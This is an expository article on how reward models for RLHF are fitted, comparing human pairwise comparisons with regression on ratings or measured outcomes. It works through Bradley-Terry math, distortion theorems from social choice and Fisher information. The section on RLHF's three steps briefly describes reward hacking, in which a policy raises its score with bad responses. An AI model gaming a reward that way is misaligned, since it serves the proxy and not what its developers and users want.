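# Training reward models on human preferences or on measured outcomes

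## How reward models learn from comparisons or from scores

Developers first train a large language model to predict each next word in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model continues a passage well but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names the right president and then continues into gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

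Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions. In reinforcement learning, a system produces some behaviour, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high numbers. In a video game, the number is the score. Nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, so RLHF gets its number from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The reward model learns from human judgments, usually of the form "A is better than B".

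RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert compares it with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. RLHF is used for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, and Lambert notes that it relies on noisier data and a proxy for the real goal.

Some critics think human judgments are the weak part of training reward models on comparisons. A rater who prefers A to B may be careless or wrong, and the choice doesn't show how much better A is. These critics would rather use regression, the ordinary statistical method for predicting a number, to fit the reward model to measured outcomes, such as tests passed or the accuracy of a forecast.

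### The three steps of RLHF

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It starts with a language model already trained to imitate answers written by people, then adds three steps.

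1. **Collect judgments.** A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts gave a great many comparisons.
2. **Fit the reward model.** They took a language model, removed the final layer that outputs words, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjusted the network until its numbers agreed with the rankings as well as possible.
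3. **Train the policy.** "Policy" is the usual name for the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing responses. The policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards what scored well.

In the last step, the training procedure subtracts a penalty from each score. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Without it, the policy can learn to produce kinds of text that the reward model never trained on, including bad responses that score highly. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

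### From a comparison to a number

Nobody in step one gives a response a score, yet the reward model outputs one. The bridge is an assumption that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training rule from it. Give each response a positive strength $p$, and suppose that A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Now write each strength as $p=e^{r}$, so that the reward $r$ can be any number, positive or negative, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$:

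$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

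To fit the model, one picks the network weights that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise, which for a single comparison is

$$L_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the network currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance of A winning is 0.73. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the gap slightly wider. If the rater picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes more strongly to narrow the gap. The strength of each push is the probability the network gave to the verdict that did not occur, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If 100 people judge the pair and 73 pick A, the 73 weak pushes to widen the gap cancel the 27 strong pushes to narrow it, and the gap stays at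 1.

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the reward difference between two responses as well as their order, and it infers the size from how often people agree on which is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that real datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair, so they don't show how often people agree. The network can only estimate this from other pairs that it treats as similar.

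### Fitting scores directly

A regression reward model skips the detour. A person gives one response a rating $s$, and the network learns to predict it by minimising the squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=(r(x,y)-s)^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. If the rating is 3 and the network predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64. If three people rate the response 2, 3 and 4, the prediction with the smallest total loss is their average, 3.

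Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models this way at Nvidia. At least three people rated each of about 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the models learned to predict all five scores. Regression can also use comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and fitted the difference between the two rewards to that amount, again by squared error.

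The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, while squared error on individual ratings also constrains their absolute values. If we add 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt, the pair above scores 101.5 and 100.5. The gap is still 1, so the predicted chance is still 73% and the Bradley-Terry loss is unchanged. The same holds for any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, because the factor $e^{f(x)}$ appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. Under squared error, the same shift would make every prediction for that prompt miss its rating by about 100.

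Wang and colleagues prefer regression because a Bradley-Terry model gives each prompt its own arbitrary zero, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Whether that harms the policy depends on how the third step of RLHF uses the scores.

### Why the size of a reward matters

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics of that step. Call the starting model the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

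$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

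The best policy has an exact formula. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$, which is the same as the average of $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The expression $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ becomes a proper probability distribution once we divide it by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments coincide, so

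$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, the trained policy writes A 52% of the time. With a gap of 1 it writes A 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. A ranks above B in all three cases, so anyone who fits a reward model is choosing how large the reward gaps are as well as how the responses rank, whether or not the data include the sizes of those gaps.

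The formula also shows that each prompt's arbitrary zero is mostly harmless. Adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the best policy does not change, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Uneven offsets still make training less steady, so developers usually normalise the scores to limit this effect. Doubling all rewards is also harmless in principle, because it is equivalent to halving $\beta$.

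The formula treats each prompt separately, as if the policy could be perfect on all of them at once. But a real policy has one set of weights, so a change that helps on one prompt can hurt on another. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a training run that used Rafailov and colleagues' method, which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher at the end than at the start. If training improves results on some prompts at the expense of others, the relative size of gaps on different prompts matters, such as whether a gap on a medical question counts for more than a gap on a spelling correction.

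### Order, size and three kinds of error

Data that record only which response is better are ordinal. Data are cardinal if the size of a difference is meaningful, so that one can add differences and trade them off. For example, an improvement of 5 is worth exactly five improvements of 1. Prices are nearly cardinal if each additional dollar is worth the same to the rater.

Ratings are written as numbers but often convey only an order, so the step from 0 to 1 on a helpfulness scale may not be worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. Wang and colleagues call their ratings ordinal when choosing a statistic to measure agreement between raters, but they train with squared error, which treats the steps as equal. Ratings can also be coarser than comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up using the same responses, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people directly compare the two responses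 to each prompt. Raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with identical helpfulness ratings.

Both sorts of data contain errors, and it helps to sort these by what would cure them.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models, and asks which is better. Readers will disagree, and no reward model can predict the next reader's verdict with certainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as fixed and each verdict as the toss of a weighted coin, whose weighting depends on the difference in reward between the two responses. A single verdict gives little information about that weighting, but it can be estimated from many.

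Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data or knowledge. More than 96% of Ouyang and colleagues' data was in English, so their reward model had little basis for scoring a response in Swahili. Comparisons of Swahili responses would have reduced this uncertainty much more than further comparisons of English ones.

Systematic error biases labels in the same direction each time. *HelpSteer2* observes that longer answers tend to be more helpful, and a reward model trained on simple verdicts can learn to reward length itself. If raters also tend to favour long answers when the extra length adds nothing, collecting more of their labels will only reinforce the error.

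### The proposal in three claims

The case for replacing human preferences with measured numbers rests on claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Human labels are too noisy to train on well. Even the contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues had screened agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.
2. Orderings discard information that training needs, which Whitfill and Slocum offer a proof of.
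3. Fitting a reward model to measured numbers would repair both faults.

More labels average out random disagreement but don't reduce a shared bias, so the claim about noise is of little use unless it specifies the kind of noise. The claim about measured numbers involves two changes at once. The first is whether the data record a person's opinion of a response or a measured outcome, meaning something the response did. The second is whether the reward model is fitted by ranking pairs or by regression on numbers, and all four combinations of data and fitting method exist.

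| | Fitted by ranking | Fitted by regression |
|---|---|---|
| **Opinion recorded** | Ouyang and colleagues: contractors' rankings, Bradley-Terry loss | Wang and colleagues: ratings from 0 to 4, squared error |
| **Outcome recorded** | Lambert: pairs that put a correct maths solution above an incorrect one | Christiano and colleagues: total points earned in a simulator, squared error |

Reward models trained on "correct" and "incorrect" labels for single answers, which Lambert's textbook calls outcome reward models, don't quite fit the table. They predict the probability that an answer is right, using a loss designed for yes-or-no labels instead of squared error. But they resemble regression models because each response has its own target and doesn't need to be compared with another.

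A reward model trained on test results by regression might well outperform one trained on opinions by ranking. From that comparison alone, we could not tell whether the improvement came from the test results or the regression.

### Why the early work chose comparisons

Christiano and colleagues considered asking people to score clips but chose comparisons, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. Contractors needed only three to five seconds for an average comparison, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

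They also ran a test without human labels. The simulators kept a true score for every clip, so the team could train one reward model on comparisons that followed the true scores exactly, and another by squared error on the scores. Neither set of labels contained human error, and the regression had strictly more information, but the comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks. The team thought this was probably because the rewards varied widely in scale, which makes them hard to predict by regression, while comparisons smooth out the differences. On the Atari games, the team had reduced the rewards to little more than plus or minus signs, which removed the problem of scale, and neither method consistently won.

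The robot result is therefore evidence against regression on raw numbers of very uneven size, but weaker evidence about regression on numbers that vary less in size. It does show that a reward model doesn't always learn better from exact measurements than from their order alone.

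## What comparisons can reveal with unlimited data

The robot result came from a limited number of clips, but critics of comparisons also argue that even if raters judged every pair of responses without making a mistake, developers still wouldn't know which model to prefer.

Several theorems show that any method of learning from comparisons does badly on some set of values. These are all worst-case results, and they don't estimate how often real values look like that.

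### The same verdicts from different priorities

Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models that answer the same three prompts. Model A avoids an error in a medical answer, and model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two prompts, so B wins two comparisons out of three. If the medical error is dangerous, avoiding it might be worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, which puts A ahead by 100 to 0.4. If the error is harmless and avoiding it is worth only 0.1, B is the better model, but the raters' three verdicts are the same.

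Their Theorem 4.1 generalises this by showing that no algorithm given only such verdicts can always pick the best model available. The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with the first model better on prompt 1 and the second better on prompt 2. It then compares two possible sets of preferences. Both rank the responses to each prompt the same way, but one puts more weight on prompt 1 and so favours the first model, while the other puts more weight on prompt 2 and favours the second. Both produce the same dataset, so the algorithm returns the same model for both and is wrong for one of them. More data doesn't help, because the two datasets remain identical at any size.

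The data in this proof don't show how much an improvement on one prompt matters relative to an improvement on another. Error and disagreement don't cause this gap, since each set of preferences belongs to a single developer who makes no mistakes. Raters could fill it by comparing whole models, but Whitfill and Slocum think it might take one person weeks to decide between, say, GPT-4o and Grok 3. They prefer to ask raters how much money each improvement is worth. Their Theorem 4.2 shows that if raters state an accurate amount for every pair of responses, and a dollar is always worth the same to them, then fitting reward differences to those amounts and maximising the average reward always selects the best available model.

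The proof of Theorem 4.1 also assumes that no third model gives the better response to both prompts. If one did, both sets of preferences would favour it and the verdicts would be enough. Real training does seem to force a choice between prompts, at least sometimes, as in the run where Whitfill and Slocum saw some examples get worse while the average improved.

### Prompts as voters

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much a developer can lose this way. It treats a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, such as replying directly or checking every step, and further training as teaching the model only which strategy to use on which prompt. The model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it has to use the same strategy on many prompts that it can't tell apart.

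Choosing that strategy is like holding an election. The prompts are the voters, the strategies are the candidates, and each prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by how good their responses are. Here is a version of Zhao and colleagues' example, for a model that can't distinguish three prompts and must pick one strategy for all of them:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
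|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The last column uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. A comes first on two ballots and last on the third, so it gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. C comes second every time and gets 3. A wins, although C has the highest total value.

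RLHF makes the same choice if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model adjusts the rewards until they predict exactly as many wins for each strategy as it had. All the strategies face the same field, so a strategy with more wins must have a higher reward. For the verdicts in the table, the fitted rewards are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards A.

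A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. If C's three scores of 0.9 were 0.1 instead, every ballot would stay the same, but C's total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the right choice. Any rule that uses only the ballots must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

Researchers who study voting measure this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable total value by the total that the method reaches. Picking A, which is worth 2.0, when C is worth 2.7 gives a ratio of 1.35. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all the values that could have produced the rankings.

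Zhao and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that with *m* strategies, every method that learns from error-free comparisons has a distortion of at least order √*m*. A simplified version of their proof shows where the square root comes from.

Suppose there are 100 strategies and the model can't tell any prompts apart. Suppose also that the prompts fall into ten equal groups, with strategy 1 best in group 1, strategy 2 best in group 2, and so on. Whatever the training method, the finished model must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than a tenth of the time. If that is strategy 7, it does the most harm when strategy 7 is worth 1 in group 7 and the others are worth almost nothing there, while on every other prompt all 100 strategies are worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

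The finished model then earns at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 per prompt. A model that always used strategy 7 would earn 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109, or 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of 51. The full theorem covers models that can distinguish some prompts, provided there are far more prompts than either strategies or categories into which the model sorts prompts.

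The values in this proof are chosen to make a particular finished model do badly. They are strange because one strategy matters enormously on a tenth of the prompts and almost nothing matters on the rest. Nobody can count the strategies inside a real language model either, so the bound doesn't predict how much any actual system loses. The result also depends on the model being unable to tell some prompts apart. If the model in the table could recognise prompt 3, the rankings would be enough for it to use A on the first two prompts and B on the third, for a total of 3.0.

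### A possible case: backtracking

Zhao and colleagues suspect that backtracking is a real strategy like C. A model backtracks when it stops, reconsiders a step and tries again, which wastes effort on an easy problem but can correct the answer to a hard one. Models also seem bad at backtracking only when it helps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, another model, classified most of the backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 on ten problems as correcting no error.

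To test whether raters would penalize backtracking, they took 50 questions each from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten responses to each question. They paired a correct response that backtracked with a correct one that didn't, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater. With instructions modelled on those that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors, it chose the direct response on MATH by 78% to 22%. With a short instruction to choose the better response, the margin was 94% to 6%. On LiveBench, the margins were 52% to 41% with the first set of instructions and 70% to 30% with the short one.

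The first test compared the longest backtracking response with the shortest direct one, so Zhao and colleagues repeated it with the shortest response of each kind. The direct response still came out ahead on both benchmarks under both instructions, by 12 to 56 percentage points.

This is decent evidence that this kind of rater dislikes unnecessary backtracking, though the 52% to 41% result, on 50 pairs at most, could easily be due to chance. It is weaker evidence that comparisons mislead training. The rater was a language model, and both responses in every pair were correct, so preferring the shorter one may well have been right. Backtracking is useful on questions where the direct response is wrong, and the test left those out. Whether backtracking would lose overall depends on how common those questions are.

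### What noise reveals

So far we have assumed that raters make no errors, and this makes the problem so hard. If their choices are instead random in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, enough comparisons reveal the size of each difference as well as its direction.

Suppose a rater comparing responses A and C on prompt 1 picks A with probability $\sigma(u_A-u_C)$, where $u$ is the value of a response. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0.9, A wins 52% of the time. If C is worth only 0.1, A wins 71% of the time. A developer with many verdicts on this pair can tell the two cases apart. If raters always picked the better response, A would win every time in both cases, and the developer could not distinguish them.

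The noise therefore carries the cardinal information. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make the same point in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*: as choices follow the true order more reliably, they reveal less about the intensity of preferences, and choices that always follow it reveal nothing about intensity. Critics of human preference labels complain that the labels are noisy and that they record only order. These complaints are in tension, because removing all the noise would make the second one entirely true.

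But the reply works only if the noise has the right form. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a fixed true value, and each rater adds a personal error to it. The difference between a rater's errors on two responses must follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of responses.

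Whitfill and Slocum give an example that violates the last assumption. In one pair, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same reward gap. Agreement between raters measures the gap in value relative to the raters' error. Correcting the spelling adds little value, but almost nobody misjudges it. If most raters can't spot a serious medical error, however, their choices will be split almost evenly despite the large gap in value.

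Even if the assumptions held, rewards would be hard to estimate accurately from pairs with almost unanimous verdicts. A response that wins 99% of the time has a reward lead of 4.6, while one that wins 99.9% of the time leads by 6.9. A tiny error in the estimated percentage therefore becomes a large error in the reward, which is why Sun and colleagues' analysis favours comparing responses that are fairly close in value.

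Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets have only one label per pair. This is a serious limitation with a finite dataset, but less so with unlimited data. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true reward differences from sparse comparisons as their number grows, because it pools what it learns from similar responses. Their proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the network's description of a response and that the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

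Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 provides another argument against the reply. It assumes that raters choose A over B with probability $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$. This is also a Bradley-Terry model, but now the value of a response is its strength instead of the logarithm of its strength. Responses worth 0.9 and 0.1 produce a 90% win rate, and so do responses worth 0.009 and 0.001. The verdicts therefore reveal the ratios between values within a prompt, but not how much the prompt matters. The worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to *m*, which is faster than √*m* even though the verdicts contain more information than before. It grows faster because Theorem 3.4 lets some prompts matter far more than others, whereas Theorem 3.3 holds even if the strategies' values add up to the same total on every prompt.

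Comparisons of responses to the same prompt can't rule out that people choose by this rule, because both versions of the model fit exactly the same win rates. Theorem 3.4 doesn't show that people do choose this way, but a developer who infers the size of a difference from noise in the comparisons has to assume which version is right.

### Raters who disagree

Another difficulty appears once the verdicts come from different people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let every user follow a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with values between 0 and 1. A user picks A over B with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_A-u_B))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more consistent choices. The goal is the highest average value across users, on a single prompt. They prove that if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

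$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses, however many users take part.

To illustrate their construction with numbers, let $\kappa$ be 10 and suppose that one user in 21 gets a value of 1 from response *a* and 0 from every other response. The other 20 users get 0 from *a* and 0.01 from every other response. The first user picks *a* almost every time, nearly 50 percentage points above chance. Each of the others picks against *a* 52.5% of the time, 2.5 points above chance. Together, the 20 offset the first user, so *a* wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other responses are also split evenly. The data therefore don't reveal which response is *a*, even though its average value is five times that of any other.

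This happens because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A preference 100 times as strong moves the probability of a verdict away from 50% by only 20 times as many percentage points, so averaging people's verdicts is different from averaging their values. If the users were much noisier, with $\kappa$ equal to 1, they would stay on the nearly straight part of the curve and the bound would be only 1.08.

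Unlike the √*m* result, this bound doesn't grow with the number of responses. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it by looking for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a drift penalty, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 25 when $\kappa$ is 10.

When drift is limited, Gölz and colleagues find cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$. In their example, raters mostly see comparisons that involve a popular response *c*, so the reward model fits those well but is wrong about the rarely compared pair *a* and *b*. The starting model hardly ever produces *c*, and the limit on drift prevents the policy from moving far enough to use it. Training then depends on the incorrect rewards for *a* and *b*.

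That case depends on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the starting model writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) examine this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle.

Typical losses can also be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person and used separate ratings to measure the result. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group of drinkers fared worst. A method that used group membership to serve different coffees to different people reduced this to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite and the policy is free to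 choose it. A chatbot has far more than four possible responses, but the result illustrates how much distortion depends on the extent to which people actually disagree.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that for many purposes a reward model doesn't have to match the size of the true rewards. It only has to be what they call order-consistent, which means that it ranks responses as the true reward would. Suppose a system writes several answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order leaves the system's choice unchanged. For example, true rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and learned rewards of 1, 10 and 1,000 lead to the same choice.

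A reward model can learn the order of responses even if the raters' noise doesn't follow the logistic curve. Sun and colleagues assume only that raters are right at least half the time and do better when the gap between the responses is larger. If raters share a bias that makes them usually wrong about some kind of response, this assumption fails as well, and the learned order will contain the mistake.

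Their argument is correct for choosing among finished answers, and it doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorems. A system that picks the best answer separately for each prompt never has to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. In the table above, it would choose A's answer twice and B's once.

Sun and colleagues go further and claim that changing the sizes of rewards won't affect the results of optimisation, which is too strong for the usual form of RLHF. With a drift penalty, the policy's probabilities depend on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their order. As the penalty shrinks to zero, only the top response matters, so order is enough, but only if the model can choose freely on each prompt. When prompts share one set of weights, the sizes of the gaps determine which prompts the training favours. Sun and colleagues didn't test this, because they evaluated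 their reward models by picking the best of several answers, partly to avoid the instability of reinforcement learning.

Ordering responses across different prompts wouldn't fix the problem either. In the table, the three scores of 1 rank first, C's three scores next and the zeros last, whether C scores 0.9 or 0.1.

*GOPO* (2026) trains a policy on ranks by building the order of the responses directly into the reinforcement learning update, so training doesn't rely on reward sizes derived from ordinal data. This is a sensible way to avoid untrustworthy magnitudes. But ranks contain no information about which prompts matter more, so how much to weight each prompt has to be a design choice.

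### Adding a few questions about size

If order alone is too little, a developer still may not need a complete set of numerical values. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) studies elections in which voters and candidates are points in a space, and the distance from a voter to the winner measures how badly the result suits that voter. With two candidates and only the votes, the best guaranteed distortion is 3. If voters also report whether they prefer their candidate by a factor of at least about 2.4, the guarantee improves to 1.83. Exact strengths of preference would improve it only to 1.41, because knowing that a voter finds one candidate twice as good as the other doesn't reveal whether that voter has more at stake than someone else. The assumption about distances rules out some of the extreme cases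 in Zhao and colleagues' setting, so these figures don't carry over directly to language models.

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*. Their voting rule uses each voter's complete ranking of *m* candidates and a few values that the voter supplies. Each voter first gives the value of their favourite. The rule then uses binary search to find the lowest-ranked candidate worth at least some fraction of that value, such as half, with the voter valuing each candidate checked. It repeats the search for smaller fractions and treats all the candidates between two successive cut-offs as equally valuable. The winner is the candidate with the highest total estimated value across voters.

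With 1,000 candidates, each search takes about ten questions. About ten searches are enough to estimate the whole list, so the rule needs on the order of 100 values per voter instead of 1,000. For *m* candidates, it needs about log² *m* values per voter, and its distortion stays below a constant however large *m* becomes. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that about log *m* values would be enough.

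Zhao and colleagues present this as the most promising way around their theorem, and describe the amount of cardinal data as small. It is small compared with asking for every value, but the count is per voter, and in their analogy each prompt is a voter. For every prompt, a developer would need a full ranking of the strategies and perhaps 100 valuations, all on the same scale. The guarantee is also a worst-case bound like the others, and a constant distortion can still be well above 1. However, Amanatidis and colleagues show that the valuations don't have to be precise. If every stated value is within a fixed factor of the truth, such as two, the constant gets worse but the distortion still doesn't grow with *m*.

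## How much one noisy comparison or score tells

A developer with money for, say, 10,000 judgments needs to know which kind of judgment gets the estimated rewards closest to the true ones. The answer depends on how noisy the judgments are and how far apart the responses are.

### The information in a verdict

Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about an unknown number, here the true reward gap Δ between responses A and B. A label carries a lot of information if a small change in Δ would noticeably change the expected labels relative to their random scatter. Information from independent labels adds up, and with many labels the best estimate of Δ has a standard error of about one divided by the square root of the total information. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels.

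Suppose a rater perceives the gap with a random error that follows a logistic distribution of scale 1. If the rater reports only which response seems better, the chance of picking A is $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. For a yes-or-no label, Fisher information is the squared slope of this probability divided by the variance of the label. Both the slope and the variance equal $p(1-p)$, so

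$$I_{\text{verdict}}=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

If the rater instead reports the perceived gap as a number, the Fisher information is 1/3 whatever the true gap. Fisher information is the variance of the slope of the log-probability with respect to the unknown, which here is the true gap. For logistic noise, that slope is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3.

| True gap | Better response wins | Information in a verdict | Share of 1/3 kept | Verdicts needed for a standard error of 0.2 | Break-even noise in scores |
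|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 75% | 100 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 59% | 127 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 14% | 553 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2% | 3,760 | 8.7 |

With reported numbers, 75 labels would be enough in every row. Verdicts are almost as good as numbers when the responses are close. When the gap between responses is large, verdicts still give the right order but almost no information about the size of the gap.

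The average loss of information can be estimated from how often raters disagree, because $p(1-p)$ is half the chance that two of them disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors disagreed about 27% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, each of their verdicts carried about 0.135 units of information on average, or 40% of what the perceived gap would have carried.

Developers can improve on that average by choosing pairs carefully. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to select comparisons. It favours pairs that cover different parts of the reward model's internal representation of responses, and avoids pairs with an obvious winner.

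### When two scores beat one comparison

Raters usually score each response separately instead of reporting a gap. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has variance $2s^2$ and gives $1/(2s^2)$ units of information about the gap. The last column of the table shows the break-even noise, which is the value of $s$ at which this equals $p(1-p)$. Two scores give more information than one comparison if $s$ is below about 1.4 for equal responses, or below about 3.3 for a gap of 3.

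We can estimate $s$ by assuming that raters compare responses by silently scoring both and picking the higher. Logistic noise of scale 1 has a standard deviation of 1.81, so the error in each silent score would have a standard deviation of 1.81/√2, or 1.28. Writing down scores with that much error would tell us more than a verdict, whatever the gap between the responses, though only slightly more when they are equally good.

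But scoring both responses takes two answers, while comparing them takes only one. If a comparison takes as long as a single score, two scores should be measured against two comparisons, and the break-even noise falls to 1.0 for equal responses and 2.4 for a gap of 3. With an error of 1.28 per score, comparisons are then more informative for gaps below about 1.5, where raters pick the better response up to 81% of the time, and scores are more informative for larger gaps.

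### Experiments on people

A set of scores contains at least as much information as the ranking derived from it, since anyone can compute the ranking from the scores. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its model of ratings with at least three levels, replacing the ratings with their ranking loses Fisher information about every combination of the model's parameters, even if the ranking keeps the ties.

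The argument assumes that people make the same errors whichever question they answer. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 workers, assigning each worker at random to score items or to compare them in pairs. They then turned the scores into verdicts and counted the errors. A longer version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives these results:

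| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
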